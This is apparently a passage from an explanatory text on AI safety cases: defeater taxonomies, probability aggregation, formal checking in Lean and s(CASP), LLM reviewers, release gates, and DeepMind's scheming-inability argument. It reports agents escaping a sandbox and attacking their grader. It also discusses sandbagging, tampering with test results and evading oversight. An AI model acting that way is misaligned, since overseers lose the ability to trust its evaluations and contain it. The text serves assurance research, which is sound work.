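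The sets can also settle a question that the labelling leaves open. Suppose someone objects that nobody ever examined the output of run 40. A4 and A5 both attack this objection, because each rests on a reading of that output. Both are undecided, so the labelling marks the objection as undecided too. But each of the two largest sets contains one of these attackers, so the objection fails whichever side is right.

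Jureta and colleagues apply Dung's ideas to checking whether a computer system complies with the law. In their example, a hospital doctor sends a patient's file to a colleague by way of a nurse, and an engineer claims this keeps the information confidential, as American health privacy law requires. Someone objects that nurses who don't know the law may be careless with the file. The engineer answers that the nurses will receive training, and the claim is accepted again. Their procedure uses only the labels accepted and rejected, which is enough when no attacks form a loop.

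They also predict that the outcome will depend on who objects. If nobody represents the patients, the tree of arguments will be shallow and the claim will pass. The main danger in using the procedure on a safety case is that it accepts any argument nobody has attacked. M's case would get the best possible labels before any reviewer had read it. The procedure also gives a weak objection the same power as a strong one, so reviewers have to decide which objections are credible before they label anything.

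### What real defeaters look like

A developer searching systematically for defeaters needs some idea of what to look for. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) sorted published defeaters into seven categories. They searched papers from 2004 to 2024, many of which contained partial safety cases that did not mention defeaters. After adding their own work on small drones, they had six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of them independently gave each defeater a descriptive code, and they then merged overlapping codes. The drone examples in this table are theirs, and the others are invented.

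| Category | Drone example | Possible example for M |
|---|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The battery won't fail if it works correctly | P2 rests on I, which rests on P2 |
| Contextual | Strong wind drains the battery faster than expected | Customers connect M to software that the testers never used |
| Evidence validity | Tests of maximum wind speed left out turbulence | The graders ignored partly finished tasks |
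| Requirements | The interference detector is not sensitive enough | The definition of "severe harm" leaves out harm that builds up slowly |
| Structural | There is no backup transmitter | The filter and the account checks fail together |
| Adversarial | Someone jams the radio link | A customer disguises forbidden requests |
| Uncertainty | Something unforeseen confuses the obstacle detector | A route to harm exists that nobody has imagined |

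These categories describe where a doubt comes from, whereas "rebutting", "undermining" and "undercutting" describe what it challenges. A reviewer can classify the same doubt both ways. For example, a disguised request that gets past the filter is adversarial in origin and undermines P4.

Six arguments are a small sample, and Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that publicly available cases are scarce and that their categories overlap. They also warn that people who work through fixed categories may stop thinking of new problems. The cases concern physical machines controlled by software, so the list may miss problems specific to language models. For example, it has no obvious category for a model that fails a test on purpose. The last row of the table is more an admission of ignorance than a defeater, because "something unforeseen may happen" gives the developer nothing specific to investigate.

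Barrett and colleagues wrote a checklist for arguments that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. It covers fallacies, uncertainty about the future, incompleteness and cognitive biases. One entry is to check whether a word such as "uplift" (the extra help a model gives an attacker) has a stricter meaning at the top of the argument than lower down. Another is a suggestion to include at least one threat that nobody in the literature is discussing, which is a sensible precaution because checklists can narrow what people consider.

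### Recording a defeater

A list of defeaters is hard to review if each entry is a single sentence. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good documentation, and organised the form around the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. A header records the defeater's type, version, date and status, which may be open, mitigated or residual. A card for the missing fine-tuning test might read as follows:

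| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type and status | Evidence validity, open |
| What | The testers never fine-tuned M on the task, which casts doubt on P2 |
| Why | Prompts can miss an ability that fine-tuning brings out |
| Who | A reviewer who has tested other models |
| When | Before release, and again after any update to M |
| Where | The tests behind P1 |
| How | Fine-tune M on examples of the task and repeat the tests |
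| Residual risk | Someone else may have better examples |

The "when" entry would help with evidence that goes out of date, which the ordinary GSN marks do not show. The card also shows later readers why someone dismissed a defeater, a record Gohar and colleagues think is especially important.

Gohar and colleagues filled in cards for a drone and for a molecular circuit made of DNA. The drone card covers a system that combines several sensors to detect nearby aircraft. When the sensors disagree, for instance because of radar clutter, the system may switch between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The proposed mitigation keeps the camera from pointing too near the sun, which might prevent problems from glare but would do nothing about radar clutter. A reviewer can spot the mismatch because the card puts the problem and the remedy on the same page. Gohar and colleagues have not yet tested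 the cards with users, and they warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer documents many small defeaters and leaves out the serious ones.

### Residual doubt

Some defeaters survive every attempt to remove them. A residual doubt is a defeater that people have examined, failed to remove and knowingly accepted. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish three categories, to which Barrett and colleagues add a fourth:

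- Deductiveness doubt concerns the logic of the argument, such as a step that the developer could not make deductive.
- Evidential doubt concerns the evidence. M's developer might accept that the same small group graded every test.
- Interior doubt concerns a step that is logically valid but may not be sound in the setting where the developer uses it.
- Contextual doubt, the category that Barrett and colleagues propose, concerns things outside the developer's control. In the fourth month, another company might release software that makes M more capable.

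Any residual doubt has to be minor, because the case fails if a significant defeater remains. For minor doubts, writers using Assurance 2.0 weigh the evidence as if the doubt were absent and decide separately whether to accept the risk it brings. Barrett and colleagues apply this to an example in which a developer promises to take its model offline within seven days of a new type of cyberattack, which relies on noticing the attack within one day. They think it quite likely that monitoring would miss some attacks, because attackers try to hide, but they assume for the example that the only remaining doubt is about how quickly attacks are detected.

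To accept the doubt knowingly, someone still has to estimate how likely slow detection is and how much harm it would allow. The attack is new by definition, so nobody can say much about the harm. Barrett and colleagues found no method for this assessment in Assurance 2.0, and suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to absorb harm that nobody predicted. Developers may also label a serious doubt "residual" because they have run out of time. A reviewer can guard against this by asking why the doubt could not change the conclusion.

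### How doubt adds up

Small doubts add up when an argument needs several premises at once. The tests route to C needs P1, P2, P3 and P5. Suppose reviewers think each is 95% likely to be true. The probability that all four are true depends on how the premises are related:

| What the reviewers know | Probability that all four are true |
|---|---|
| Each is 95% likely, and they are independent | About 81% |
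| Each is 95% likely, with nothing known about how they are related | Between 80% and 95% |
| The same, but with no estimate for P2 | Between 0% and 95% |

If the premises are independent, the reviewers multiply their probabilities and get 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. If they don't know how the premises are related, they have to consider the extremes. Each premise has a 5% chance of being false. In the worst case, no two premises are ever false together, so the chances of failure add up to 20%, leaving an 80% chance that all four premises are true. In the best case, the premises are all true or all false together, perhaps because one team did all the work and was either competent or not, and the chance of failure is only 5%.

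If P2 has no estimate, the probability that all four premises are true could be anywhere from 0, if P2 is certainly false, to 95%, if P2 is certainly true and the other three are either all true or all false. Leaving P2 out and treating the other three as independent would give a much more reassuring figure of about 86%.

The lower figure comes from the "sum of doubts" rule, which gives a valid lower bound however the premises are related. Barrett and colleagues say that the rule assumes the claims are independent, but only the product rule needs that assumption.

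These calculations give the probability that one argument is sound. C is at least that likely, since it may be true even if the argument fails. A second argument can also help. Suppose P4 is also 95% likely. If all five premises are independent, the probability that at least one argument is sound is about 94%. If nothing is known about how the premises are related, it is between 90% and 95%, even if P2 has no estimate. The lower limit is 90% because the second argument needs only P4 and P5, which are both true with at least that probability. The upper limit is 95% because both arguments need P5.

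Barrett and colleagues did similar calculations for their seven-day promise. The argument's seven uncertain parts are the evidence for monitoring, for revising the safety case and for shutting the model down, plus four side-claims. They chose illustrative values of 60%, 90% and 80% for the three kinds of evidence. Combined with their values for the side-claims, these gave the promise a probability of about 20% under the product rule. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gave a lower bound of zero. They calculated that 95% confidence in the promise would require each part to be about 99.3% likely under either rule, if all seven are equally likely. The promise is only a fragment of the safety case, so the complete argument would need even higher figures. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures for claims about the future, such as whether executives would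 shut down a profitable model.

They note that alternative lines of argument might make the target easier to reach, as the second route does for M. The writer can also put the probability inside the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this when a decision-maker mainly needs a number, because the writer then has to argue for that number explicitly.

### Where the numbers come from

Calculations like these are no better than the estimates that go into them. Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates reproducible with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give forecasts, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and assigned each a role such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated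 than the site's, meaning they more closely matched how often the events happened.

They then asked the panel about eight defeaters to a published template for a cyber safety case. The panel gave seven of them a probability between 62% and 73% of being a real problem. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and resist fine-tuning. The answers changed little when they repeated the exercise ten times.

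This consistency is weak evidence that the answers are right, since copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes. Good calibration on the Metaculus questions is also weak evidence about the defeaters. A forecaster can be well calibrated by giving every question the average rate at which such events happen, without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Unlike the Metaculus questions, the defeaters had no known answers to compare with the estimates. Barrett and colleagues call their confidence in the method preliminary and think adding human experts would improve it.

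Practitioners are sceptical of numerical confidence generally. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. Some doubted that anyone could reduce varied evidence to a single number. Bloomfield and Rushby share part of this doubt. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), they hold that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement.

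A number can also make a case look more rigorous than it is. Gohar and colleagues warn in *Defeater Cards* that people can manipulate confidence measures to this end, and cite Graydon and Holloway's work on methods that give implausible results. M's developer could raise its figure without lying. If it merges P1, P2 and P3 into one premise, "the tests were sound", and assigns that 95%, the tests route has two premises and a product of about 90%, compared with 81% when the premises are written separately. Under the sum-of-doubts and product rules, adding an overlooked premise always lowers confidence unless the premise is certain, so the more careful case scores worse. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the results by hand to compensate, which Barrett and colleagues criticise as subjective.

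Unwarranted precision is a related problem. The 2025 taxonomy lists "pseudo-precision" as a fallacy and gives the example of declaring a drone safe because the forecast gusts are 17.9 metres per second and the limit is 18. A reviewer who gives C a probability of 81.45% makes the same mistake. Reporting "between 0% and 95%, because nobody has estimated P2" is less impressive, but it shows the developer which estimate is missing.

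Bloomfield and Rushby think the absolute values mean little and use them mainly for comparisons. One technique is to change an input and see how far the result moves. The result for M's two routes is 94% when all five premises are independent. Lowering P2 from 95% to 50% reduces it only to about 92%, because the safeguards provide another route, but lowering P5 to 50% instead reduces it to about 50%. The inputs are invented, but a reviewer would reach the same ranking of the premises with many other values.

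Barrett and colleagues suggest deciding which defeaters to investigate first based on such comparisons, the probability that each defeater is a real problem, and the effort it would take to find out. The developer still has to resolve or knowingly accept all of them before the case is complete. But if one of them will invalidate the case, it is better to find it early, especially when the system is already in use.

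## What software can check in a chain

M's chain has five premises and four rules, so a reviewer can check it by hand. Real cases can be much longer. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. At that length, a reviewer can easily miss an unsupported premise, and software can help find it.

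### An argument in a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof someone has written in its language. Lean and Isabelle are two widely used ones. People use them mostly for mathematics and software, but they will check any argument that fits the language. Here is M's chain in Lean:

```lean
opaque P1 : Prop
opaque P2 : Prop
opaque P3 : Prop
opaque P4 : Prop
opaque P5 : Prop
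opaque I : Prop
opaque G : Prop
opaque C : Prop

axiom h1 : P1
axiom h2 : P2
axiom h3 : P3
axiom h4 : P4
axiom h5 : P5

axiom r1 : P1 → P2 → P3 → I
axiom r2 : P4 → G
axiom r3 : I → P5 → C
axiom r4 : G → P5 → C

theorem tests_route : C := r3 (r1 h1 h2 h3) h5
theorem safeguards_route : C := r4 (r2 h4) h5

#print axioms tests_route
#print axioms safeguards_route
```

The "opaque" lines introduce eight statements as names with no content. Lean accepts each "axiom" line without proof. Axioms h1 to h5 assert the premises, and r1 to r4 are the rules. Each "theorem" line states a claim and its proof. In the first theorem, r1 combines h1, h2 and h3 into a proof of I, and r3 combines that proof with h5 into a proof of C. The proof of C has the same nested form as the reasons in justification logic.

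Lean accepts both theorems. The last two lines print the axioms that each proof used: h1, h2, h3, h5, r1 and r3 for the tests route, and h4, h5, r2 and r4 for the safeguards route. These are C's two minimal support sets, with the rules included. But Lean lists the axioms a proof used, which may be more than the claim needs. If the proof for the tests route had used h4 unnecessarily, h4 would be on its list too.

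If someone deletes the line that declares h5, both theorems fail, with an error saying that h5 is an unknown name. The developer could get Lean to accept a theorem again in several ways:

- It can write "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, where h5 used to be. Lean accepts the theorem with a warning and adds an entry called "sorryAx" to the list of axioms. This does the same job as Bloomfield and Rushby's "something missing here".
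- It can prove the weaker theorem that if P5 is true, so is C.
- It can declare C itself as an axiom. Lean allows this and gives no warning. A reviewer who reads the list of axioms will notice, but one who only checks that the file produces no errors will not.

The error shows that these two proofs need h5, but another proof might not. To rule that out, a reviewer can look for an assignment of truth values that makes all the remaining axioms true and C false. One such assignment makes P5 and C false and everything else true. The rules r3 and r4 still hold, because a rule is broken only when all its premises are true and its conclusion is false. Therefore, no valid proof can derive C from the remaining axioms. Isabelle's Nitpick tool searches for such assignments automatically.

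Lean doesn't check that the axioms are consistent. Suppose a reviewer refutes P2 and adds an axiom that P2 is false, but nobody deletes h2. Every statement now follows from the contradiction, including C and its negation, and Lean still accepts the file.

### Recording who approved the evidence

The axiom h2 asserts P2 without showing what evidence supports it or who judged that evidence good enough. Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, suggests recording both. One axiom says that if a document is good, the claim follows, and another says that the document is good. For P2, four lines would replace the axiom h2:

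```lean
opaque PromptReportIsGood : Prop
axiom e2 : PromptReportIsGood → P2
axiom signed2 : PromptReportIsGood
theorem h2 : P2 := e2 signed2
```

The list of axioms for the tests route now contains e2 and signed2 instead of h2. If a reviewer withdraws approval of the report, the developer deletes signed2 and sees which theorems fail. Rushby also suggests giving the developer and the reviewers separate versions of the second axiom, so that nobody confuses their approvals.

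He tried this on the imaginary control system with three hazards, using PVS, a proof assistant developed at his institute. He could type the argument in almost word for word, and PVS checked it in seconds. It also listed the approvals that the proof relied on, such as those for the choice of safety claim, the identification of the hazards and the estimated probabilities of two of them. Human reviewers can see from such a list which documents they have to read.

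### A proved claim and a true one

Lean's acceptance of the first theorem means that C follows from six axioms. The file would still pass if M had succeeded at the dangerous task in every test, because the developer typed the axiom for P1 by hand and Lean doesn't check it against the logs.

A developer might also try to prove the premises. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, consider a favourable case, a program with a precise definition of what must never happen. An example is a sandbox, a sealed computing environment that software must not escape. In logic, "Some input breaks this sandbox" is a Σ<sub>1</sub> statement, and one successful attack proves it. "No input breaks this sandbox" is a Π<sub>1</sub> statement. It covers every input, so failed attacks prove it only if every input has been tried.

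Kang and Kim prove that a stronger AI system cannot close this gap by trying better attacks. Their proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Under mild conditions, any automated testing procedure that always finishes will find nothing wrong with infinitely many unsafe programs. Better attacks expose more unsafe programs within a given budget, but when every attack fails, the tester still can't tell whether the program is safe or has a weakness the attacks missed. Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to real computers, which have finite memory and so a finite number of states, but there are far too many states for anyone to check them all.

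The theorem concerns methods that must work for every program, and one particular program may still have a proof of safety. The usual approach is to find an invariant, a property that is true when the program starts, that no step of the program can destroy, and that rules out the forbidden event. Engineers have verified an operating-system kernel and a compiler. But Kang and Kim point out that a proof of safety shows that the deployed system is safe only if four further conditions hold:

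- The proof checker accepts only genuine proofs.
- The mathematical theory behind it is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove this about itself.
- The formal definition of safety means what people intended.
- The mathematical model matches the deployed system.

The flaws that AI systems helped to find in Lean in 2026 violated the condition on proof checkers. Version 4.32.1 fixed one in the kernel, the part that checks proofs, and version 4.34.0 fixed three more. The remedies Kang and Kim list include running the proof through an independent checker, proving the kernel correct in another theory, and keeping the kernel small enough for people to check. This matters little for M, whose proofs fit on two lines that anyone can follow, but it matters more if an AI system writes a proof too long for people to read, since the system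 might exploit a fault that nobody has found.

Kang and Kim think the condition that failed before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the match between model and system. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox through the package registry, a service for downloading software. The tests had treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A safety proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

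Kang and Kim call a statement "assured" only when a proof is available, so by their definition passing any number of tests gives no assurance about the next input. Nobody could apply this standard to M, because their theorem needs a definition of harm so precise that a program can recognise every violation, and "severe harm" has no such definition. P2 and P5 will always rest on evidence of varying strength. Reviewers can still use Kang and Kim's four conditions as a list of premises that a developer with a formal proof may have forgotten to state.

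### Logic programs

In Lean, someone has to write the proof. In logic programming, the user writes down facts and rules and then asks a question, and the program looks for an answer. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* applies this to safety arguments using a system called s(CASP), which starts from the claim and works down to the premises. Here is M's chain when P1 and P5 are established and the rest are unknown:

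```prolog
c :- i, p5.
c :- g, p5.
i :- p1, p2, p3.
g :- p4.

p1.
p5.

#abducible p2.
#abducible p3.
#abducible p4.

?- c.
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma means "and". The three "abducible" lines let the program assume P2, P3 or P4 where that helps derive C. The last line is a query that checks whether C can be derived. One answer assumes P2 and P3, and the other assumes P4. These are the two smallest completing sets for this state of the case. For a longer argument, a program that lists every completing set may also include sets with unnecessary premises. Each answer leaves out irrelevant statements, so the one that uses the safeguards doesn't mention the tests. This helps when a case has thousands of statements. The paper recommends running such checks while people are still writing the case.

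s(CASP) supports negation as failure, written "not p2", and a stricter negation, written "-p2", which holds only if something in the file establishes that P2 is false. With the "abducible" lines removed, a reviewer can therefore distinguish a premise that nobody has supported from one that someone has refuted. The paper also describes early work on using suppositions to find defeaters automatically. For example, the program could suppose that P2 is false and report which conclusions are lost.

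A file that asserts both P2 and its opposite is inconsistent, so s(CASP) returns "no" for every query. A reviewer who queries only C may conclude that a premise is missing. Querying P1 as well would reveal the inconsistency, because that query also fails even though P1 is in the file.

| Fault in M's file | Lean | s(CASP) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has asserted P5 | Both proofs fail | The query for C fails |
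| The file asserts P2 and its opposite | Both proofs still pass | Every query fails |
| The developer asserts P2 without evidence | Passes, with h2 on the list of axioms | Passes, unless the writer adds a rule that claims need evidence |
| "The task" changes meaning between P1 and P5 | Passes | Passes |
| P5 is false of the real M | Passes | Passes |

### Does formalising an argument help?

In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), Graydon selected 72 papers from four digital libraries and found twenty that proposed writing all or part of a safety or security argument in a formal language. Six stated or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion. None of the twenty offered substantial evidence that formal methods bring a benefit or that the problem they would solve is common.

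Graydon's argument depends on the difference between formal and informal fallacies. A formal fallacy is a mistake in the form of an argument, so it would remain if meaningless symbols replaced the words. An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean. Graydon gives an example in Prolog, a logic programming language. Given that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, the program concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. It cannot detect that "bank" has two meanings, although a human reader would.

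The only one of the twenty papers to offer evidence that the problem exists cited work by William Greenwell and colleagues, who had found fallacies in three real safety arguments. Graydon went through their counts:

| Fallacy | Instances |
|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 10 |
| Omitting key evidence | 5 |
| Red herring | 5 |
| Generalising hastily from a few cases | 4 |
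| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 |
| Assuming that the whole has the properties of its parts | 2 |

None of the seven kinds is strictly formal. A proof checker would stop a writer from drawing the wrong conclusion from symbolic premises, unless the writer declared the bad inference as a rule. M's developer could do this by deleting P2 and P3 from r1, so that claim I follows from P1 alone.

Formalising also has drawbacks. The readers of a safety case include managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors, many of whom never learned formal logic. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019), who support checking safety cases in a machine-checked logic, acknowledge that people write them mainly for human readers. Graydon argues that a formal version might lead to more safety errors than it prevents if it makes the case harder to understand.

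Rushby's claim is more limited than those in some of the other papers. He would leave the judgements about hazards and evidence to people and formalise only the reasoning that connects them, so that reviewers can spend their time on the judgements. He says safety arguments are large but simple, which suits automatic checking. He asks readers how confident they are that a human reviewer would notice a small change that made a sound case unsound. In his own work, theorem provers have repeatedly found flaws in arguments he considered certain. In his 2015 report, he also complains that GSN and CAE leave parts of their notation without an exact meaning, which a formal language would force people to settle.

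Graydon replies that reviewers can't judge the premises separately from the reasoning. Suppose engineers measure how long a program takes to run while nothing interrupts it. The measurement is accurate but misleading if an argument uses it for a system with frequent interruptions, and a reviewer can discover this only by following the premise up the argument. Rushby partly answers this with "what if" experiments, where the reviewer removes a premise and sees which conclusions fail. These experiments show whether the premise is needed, but not how accurate the measurement has to be.

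Experiments could settle much of this. Graydon proposed asking one group of volunteers to check an argument for informal fallacies only and another group to check the same argument for both formal and informal fallacies, then comparing how long they take. He also proposed counting the formal fallacies that people miss, and testing how quickly and accurately readers from different professions understand formal and informal versions of one argument. He reported no results. His closest evidence was that two of Greenwell's reviewers each overlooked fallacies the other flagged. This shows that human review is unreliable, but a proof checker would also miss most of those fallacies.

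Rushby acknowledges the lack of evidence. He wrote in 2010 that he did not know whether faulty logic threatened real cases, and that experiments were the most important future task. Graydon credits him with being the only one in the survey to say so candidly. For M, writing the chain in Lean uncovered no mistake that wasn't already clear from the list of premises and rules. The most useful product was the list of axioms, which a careful person could write by hand for a chain this short. Software is probably most useful when an argument is long and changes often, because the computer can recheck the whole file after every edit.

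### Language models as reviewers

Language models can respond to what the words in an argument mean, so they might catch some of the informal fallacies that proof checkers miss. Yu and colleagues turned established criteria for reviewing safety cases into formal rules, and used the rules to write instructions for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models reviewed several GSN cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The main errors were that the models sometimes made things up and sometimes wrote reviews too general to be of much use to the people developing the case. Yu and colleagues concluded that the models could assist human reviewers but not replace them.

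They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but a review of M's case could be coherent and informative without pointing out that P2 is missing. To measure how well models find missing premises, a researcher could remove premises from sound arguments, as in Rushby's thought experiment, and count how many of the gaps each model finds.

Asking a model for objections carries less risk than asking it for a verdict. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes how a team at the University of Toronto and its partners used a language model to propose defeaters for people to assess. An engineer who asks a model whether a car's automatic brakes work at night may get a confident yes based on infrared sensors the car does not have. If the model instead invents a defeater, the engineer wastes some time investigating a groundless doubt.

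The team evaluated the method in two ways. Three reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters, and eight practitioners used the method while developing safety cases.

| Finding | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Defeaters that said concretely what the problem was, where it lay and why it mattered | 52% |
| Defeaters too irrelevant or incoherent to repair | 5% |
| Defeaters that practitioners added to their cases | 32% |
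| Defeaters that only the practitioners found | 23% |
| Defeaters that only the model found | 30% |

The last two figures suggest that people and models miss different things, which is a good reason to use both. Practitioners found the model especially useful as a check after their own first attempt. However, the user study is small, and Viger's presentation doesn't name the model. False confidence is a risk as well as false doubt. If a model proposes twenty defeaters and the developer answers them all, reviewers may conclude that the search was thorough, even though the model might have missed the one that mattered.

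Much stronger models have since replaced the four that Yu and colleagues tested, so their results should not be read as a limit on what a model can do. The clearest improvement is in formal work. Kang and Kim describe how, in October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. A model that can write those proofs could presumably translate M's chain into Lean with little trouble, but it may not be much better at judging whether the tests drew out M's full ability. In mathematics, a checker can reject bad proofs, but Kang and Kim argue that no such checker can exist for claims about the world. Even in mathematics, people have to confirm that a formal statement means what it should, and OpenAI's catalogue of formal statements listed its review status as unchecked.

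### Automated release gates

Some researchers want software to act on the results of such checks. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, Zhao proposes an automated "go" or "no go" decision in the pipeline a company uses to build, test and release software. The proposal uses machine-readable safety assertions, each recording a property, a description, how the property was measured, the result, the evidence and the conditions under which the property holds. The evidence includes a hash of the tested file, a short code that changes if the file does. This automated decision would suit P3 well, because software can compare the hash of the tested version with that of the version about to be released.

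Zhao's rules for combining assertions are less convincing. When a company merges two sets of documents for a chatbot, one with 8,000 documents and an accuracy score of 0.95 and the other with 2,000 and a score of 0.80, the rule takes the weighted average:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

A user who asks only about topics in the smaller set would still get information with a score of 0.80. For a pair of models that vote on an answer, Zhao suggests a cautious rule of taking the lower of their scores for resisting attacks. If one resists 80% of attacks and the other 60%, the pair would score 60%. But different attacks may defeat each model, so if the pair succeeds only when both models do, it could resist as few as 40%.

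Zhao tested the proposal with one illustrative walk-through of a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. After release, the chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5%. The system alerts an engineer because the rate exceeds the 3% limit, and automatically restores the previous version because it also exceeds 4%. The paper's summary says the case study demonstrates blocking releases that break the policy, but the walk-through contains no blocked release. Zhao also estimates that a full check would take seconds, but reports no timings. The paper presents the exercise as a proof of concept, and there is no evidence yet that such a gate would make good decisions about a frontier model.

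For judgements that are hard to measure, Zhao proposes a later version that also requires an expert's signed approval. This requirement closely resembles Rushby's axiom that a document is good. M's developer could automate checking P3 and collecting logs for P1, and require signatures for P2, P4 and P5.

The gate would also have to detect when an old signature no longer applies. Zhao's design rechecks only what depends on a changed component, which works if the developer has recorded every dependency. Viger describes early work on using language models to find the parts of a safety case that a change affects, even where nobody has recorded the links. So far the models have done this well only for very restricted changes, such as replacing one standard argument pattern with another throughout a case.

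An automated gate for an AI system also needs the premise that the system has not interfered with the gate, which ordinary software rarely requires. According to Kang and Kim, the agents in the July 2026 incident first attacked the program that graded their work. If M could alter its own test results, the gate would receive a false P1, and every later check could pass.

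## A full example: Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), which argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument is about as short as M's chain. In April 2026, six outside reviewers published their assessment, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The argument's central inference is valid, and DeepMind wrote down most of its premises, so the reviewers could say which ones they doubted.

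### The argument as a chain

This is an inability argument. It allows that Gemini 2.5 Pro might have bad goals and claims that the model lacks two abilities it would need to act on them. Stealth is the ability to get round oversight unnoticed. Situational awareness is the ability to learn about oneself and one's surroundings and to use that knowledge in pursuit of a goal. Let H stand for severe harm through scheming, S for top human-level stealth and A for basic situational awareness. The argument has four lines:

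1. H → (S and A).
2. Not-S or not-A.
3. Therefore, the model does not have both S and A.
4. Therefore, not-H.

If a safe opens only with both a key and a code, someone without the code cannot open it, even if they have the key. Similarly, DeepMind needs to show only that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one of the two abilities.

The first line combines two statements, one about each ability. Writing them separately gives four premises:

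| Label | Statement | DeepMind's support |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | H requires S | Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees |
| Q2 | H requires A | Expert consensus |
| Q3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks S | Five tests, with people's results for comparison |
| Q4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks A | Eleven tests |

Q1 and Q3 together give not-H, and so do Q2 and Q4. The minimal support sets are therefore {Q1, Q3} and {Q2, Q4}, and no premise is necessary. If we don't split the first line, it belongs to both sets and looks necessary, as P5 is in M's chain. The split version is more useful to a reviewer because it shows that a counterexample to Q1 would not affect the awareness route.

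DeepMind supports Q1 by comparing AI systems to employees. Companies already oversee employees through measures such as code review and security monitoring, which have usually been enough to prevent serious sabotage. If companies oversee AI systems about as well, a model would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled people to cause severe harm.

### The tests

Each of the five stealth tests gives the model a hidden objective that it must achieve without arousing suspicion. In one, a customer-support agent can resolve more tickets by secretly breaking the company's rules. In another, the model tries to nudge a person towards the wrong hiring decision. People also took the tests, and DeepMind based the pass mark on the stronger half of their results.

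The eleven awareness tests mostly check whether a model detects that something in its own set-up prevents it from finishing a task. For example, a task may call for a longer answer than a setting allows the model to write at once. The model has to find the limit and change the setting without being told to.

DeepMind tested several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The best of them passed two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives more detail on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 50 attempts at each test:

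| Tests | Strongest results | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth (5) | About 44% success at swaying decisions and about 35% on a test called Oversight Pattern | Low success rates on three tests |
| Awareness (11) | 42% success at giving itself access to a disabled tool | No successes on eight tests |

The report describes the stronger stealth results as similar to human performance. It concludes that the model often fails to reason through its situation and sometimes struggles to plan.

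Q3 and Q4 are yes-or-no statements, but the tests produced a range of success rates. A model can have a skill even if it succeeds on only some attempts, so the 42% result shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro has at least one of the skills that the awareness tests measure. To get from these results to Q4, DeepMind needs a rule for how many tests a model may pass, and how often, before it counts as having basic situational awareness. DeepMind called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

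The case also needs a premise like P3, that the tested and deployed versions are the same. DeepMind ran these tests on the version labelled 03-25, but the technical report's conclusion covers versions up to 06-17. That conclusion depends on the later versions being no better at the tests, or not enough better to matter.

The two routes do not seem equally strong. In its discussion of outside testing, the technical report says the risk of severe harm is low because of the model's limited situational awareness, and does not mention stealth. The omission is understandable, since the model did about as well as people on some stealth tests.

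### The review

The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They used Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-developed. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft. Otherwise, the reviewers relied mainly on what DeepMind had published.

Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that the group would not settle on one person's view. Together, these notes contained many of the concerns in the final review. Two members then checked the logic, taking one branch each, and criticised each other's findings. Others modelled the system, worked out how it could cause severe harm, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases.

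The reviewers list twenty logical defeaters. DeepMind had already raised ten of them in its paper, including that AI systems act faster than people, that commercial pressure might weaken oversight, and that it had few human results for comparison. The most important ones the reviewers added concern the word "or" in DeepMind's argument. They praised the paper as unusually explicit about its argument and possible defeaters, and said its gaps reflected the state of the field.

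### Why the reviewers want "and"

The reviewers describe two situations in which only one of the abilities might be enough for a model to cause severe harm. A model with stealth but no awareness could do so if its prompt supplied the information it needed. A model with awareness but no stealth could do so if the people around it were willing to go along with its actions, or if it persuaded them to reduce their oversight.

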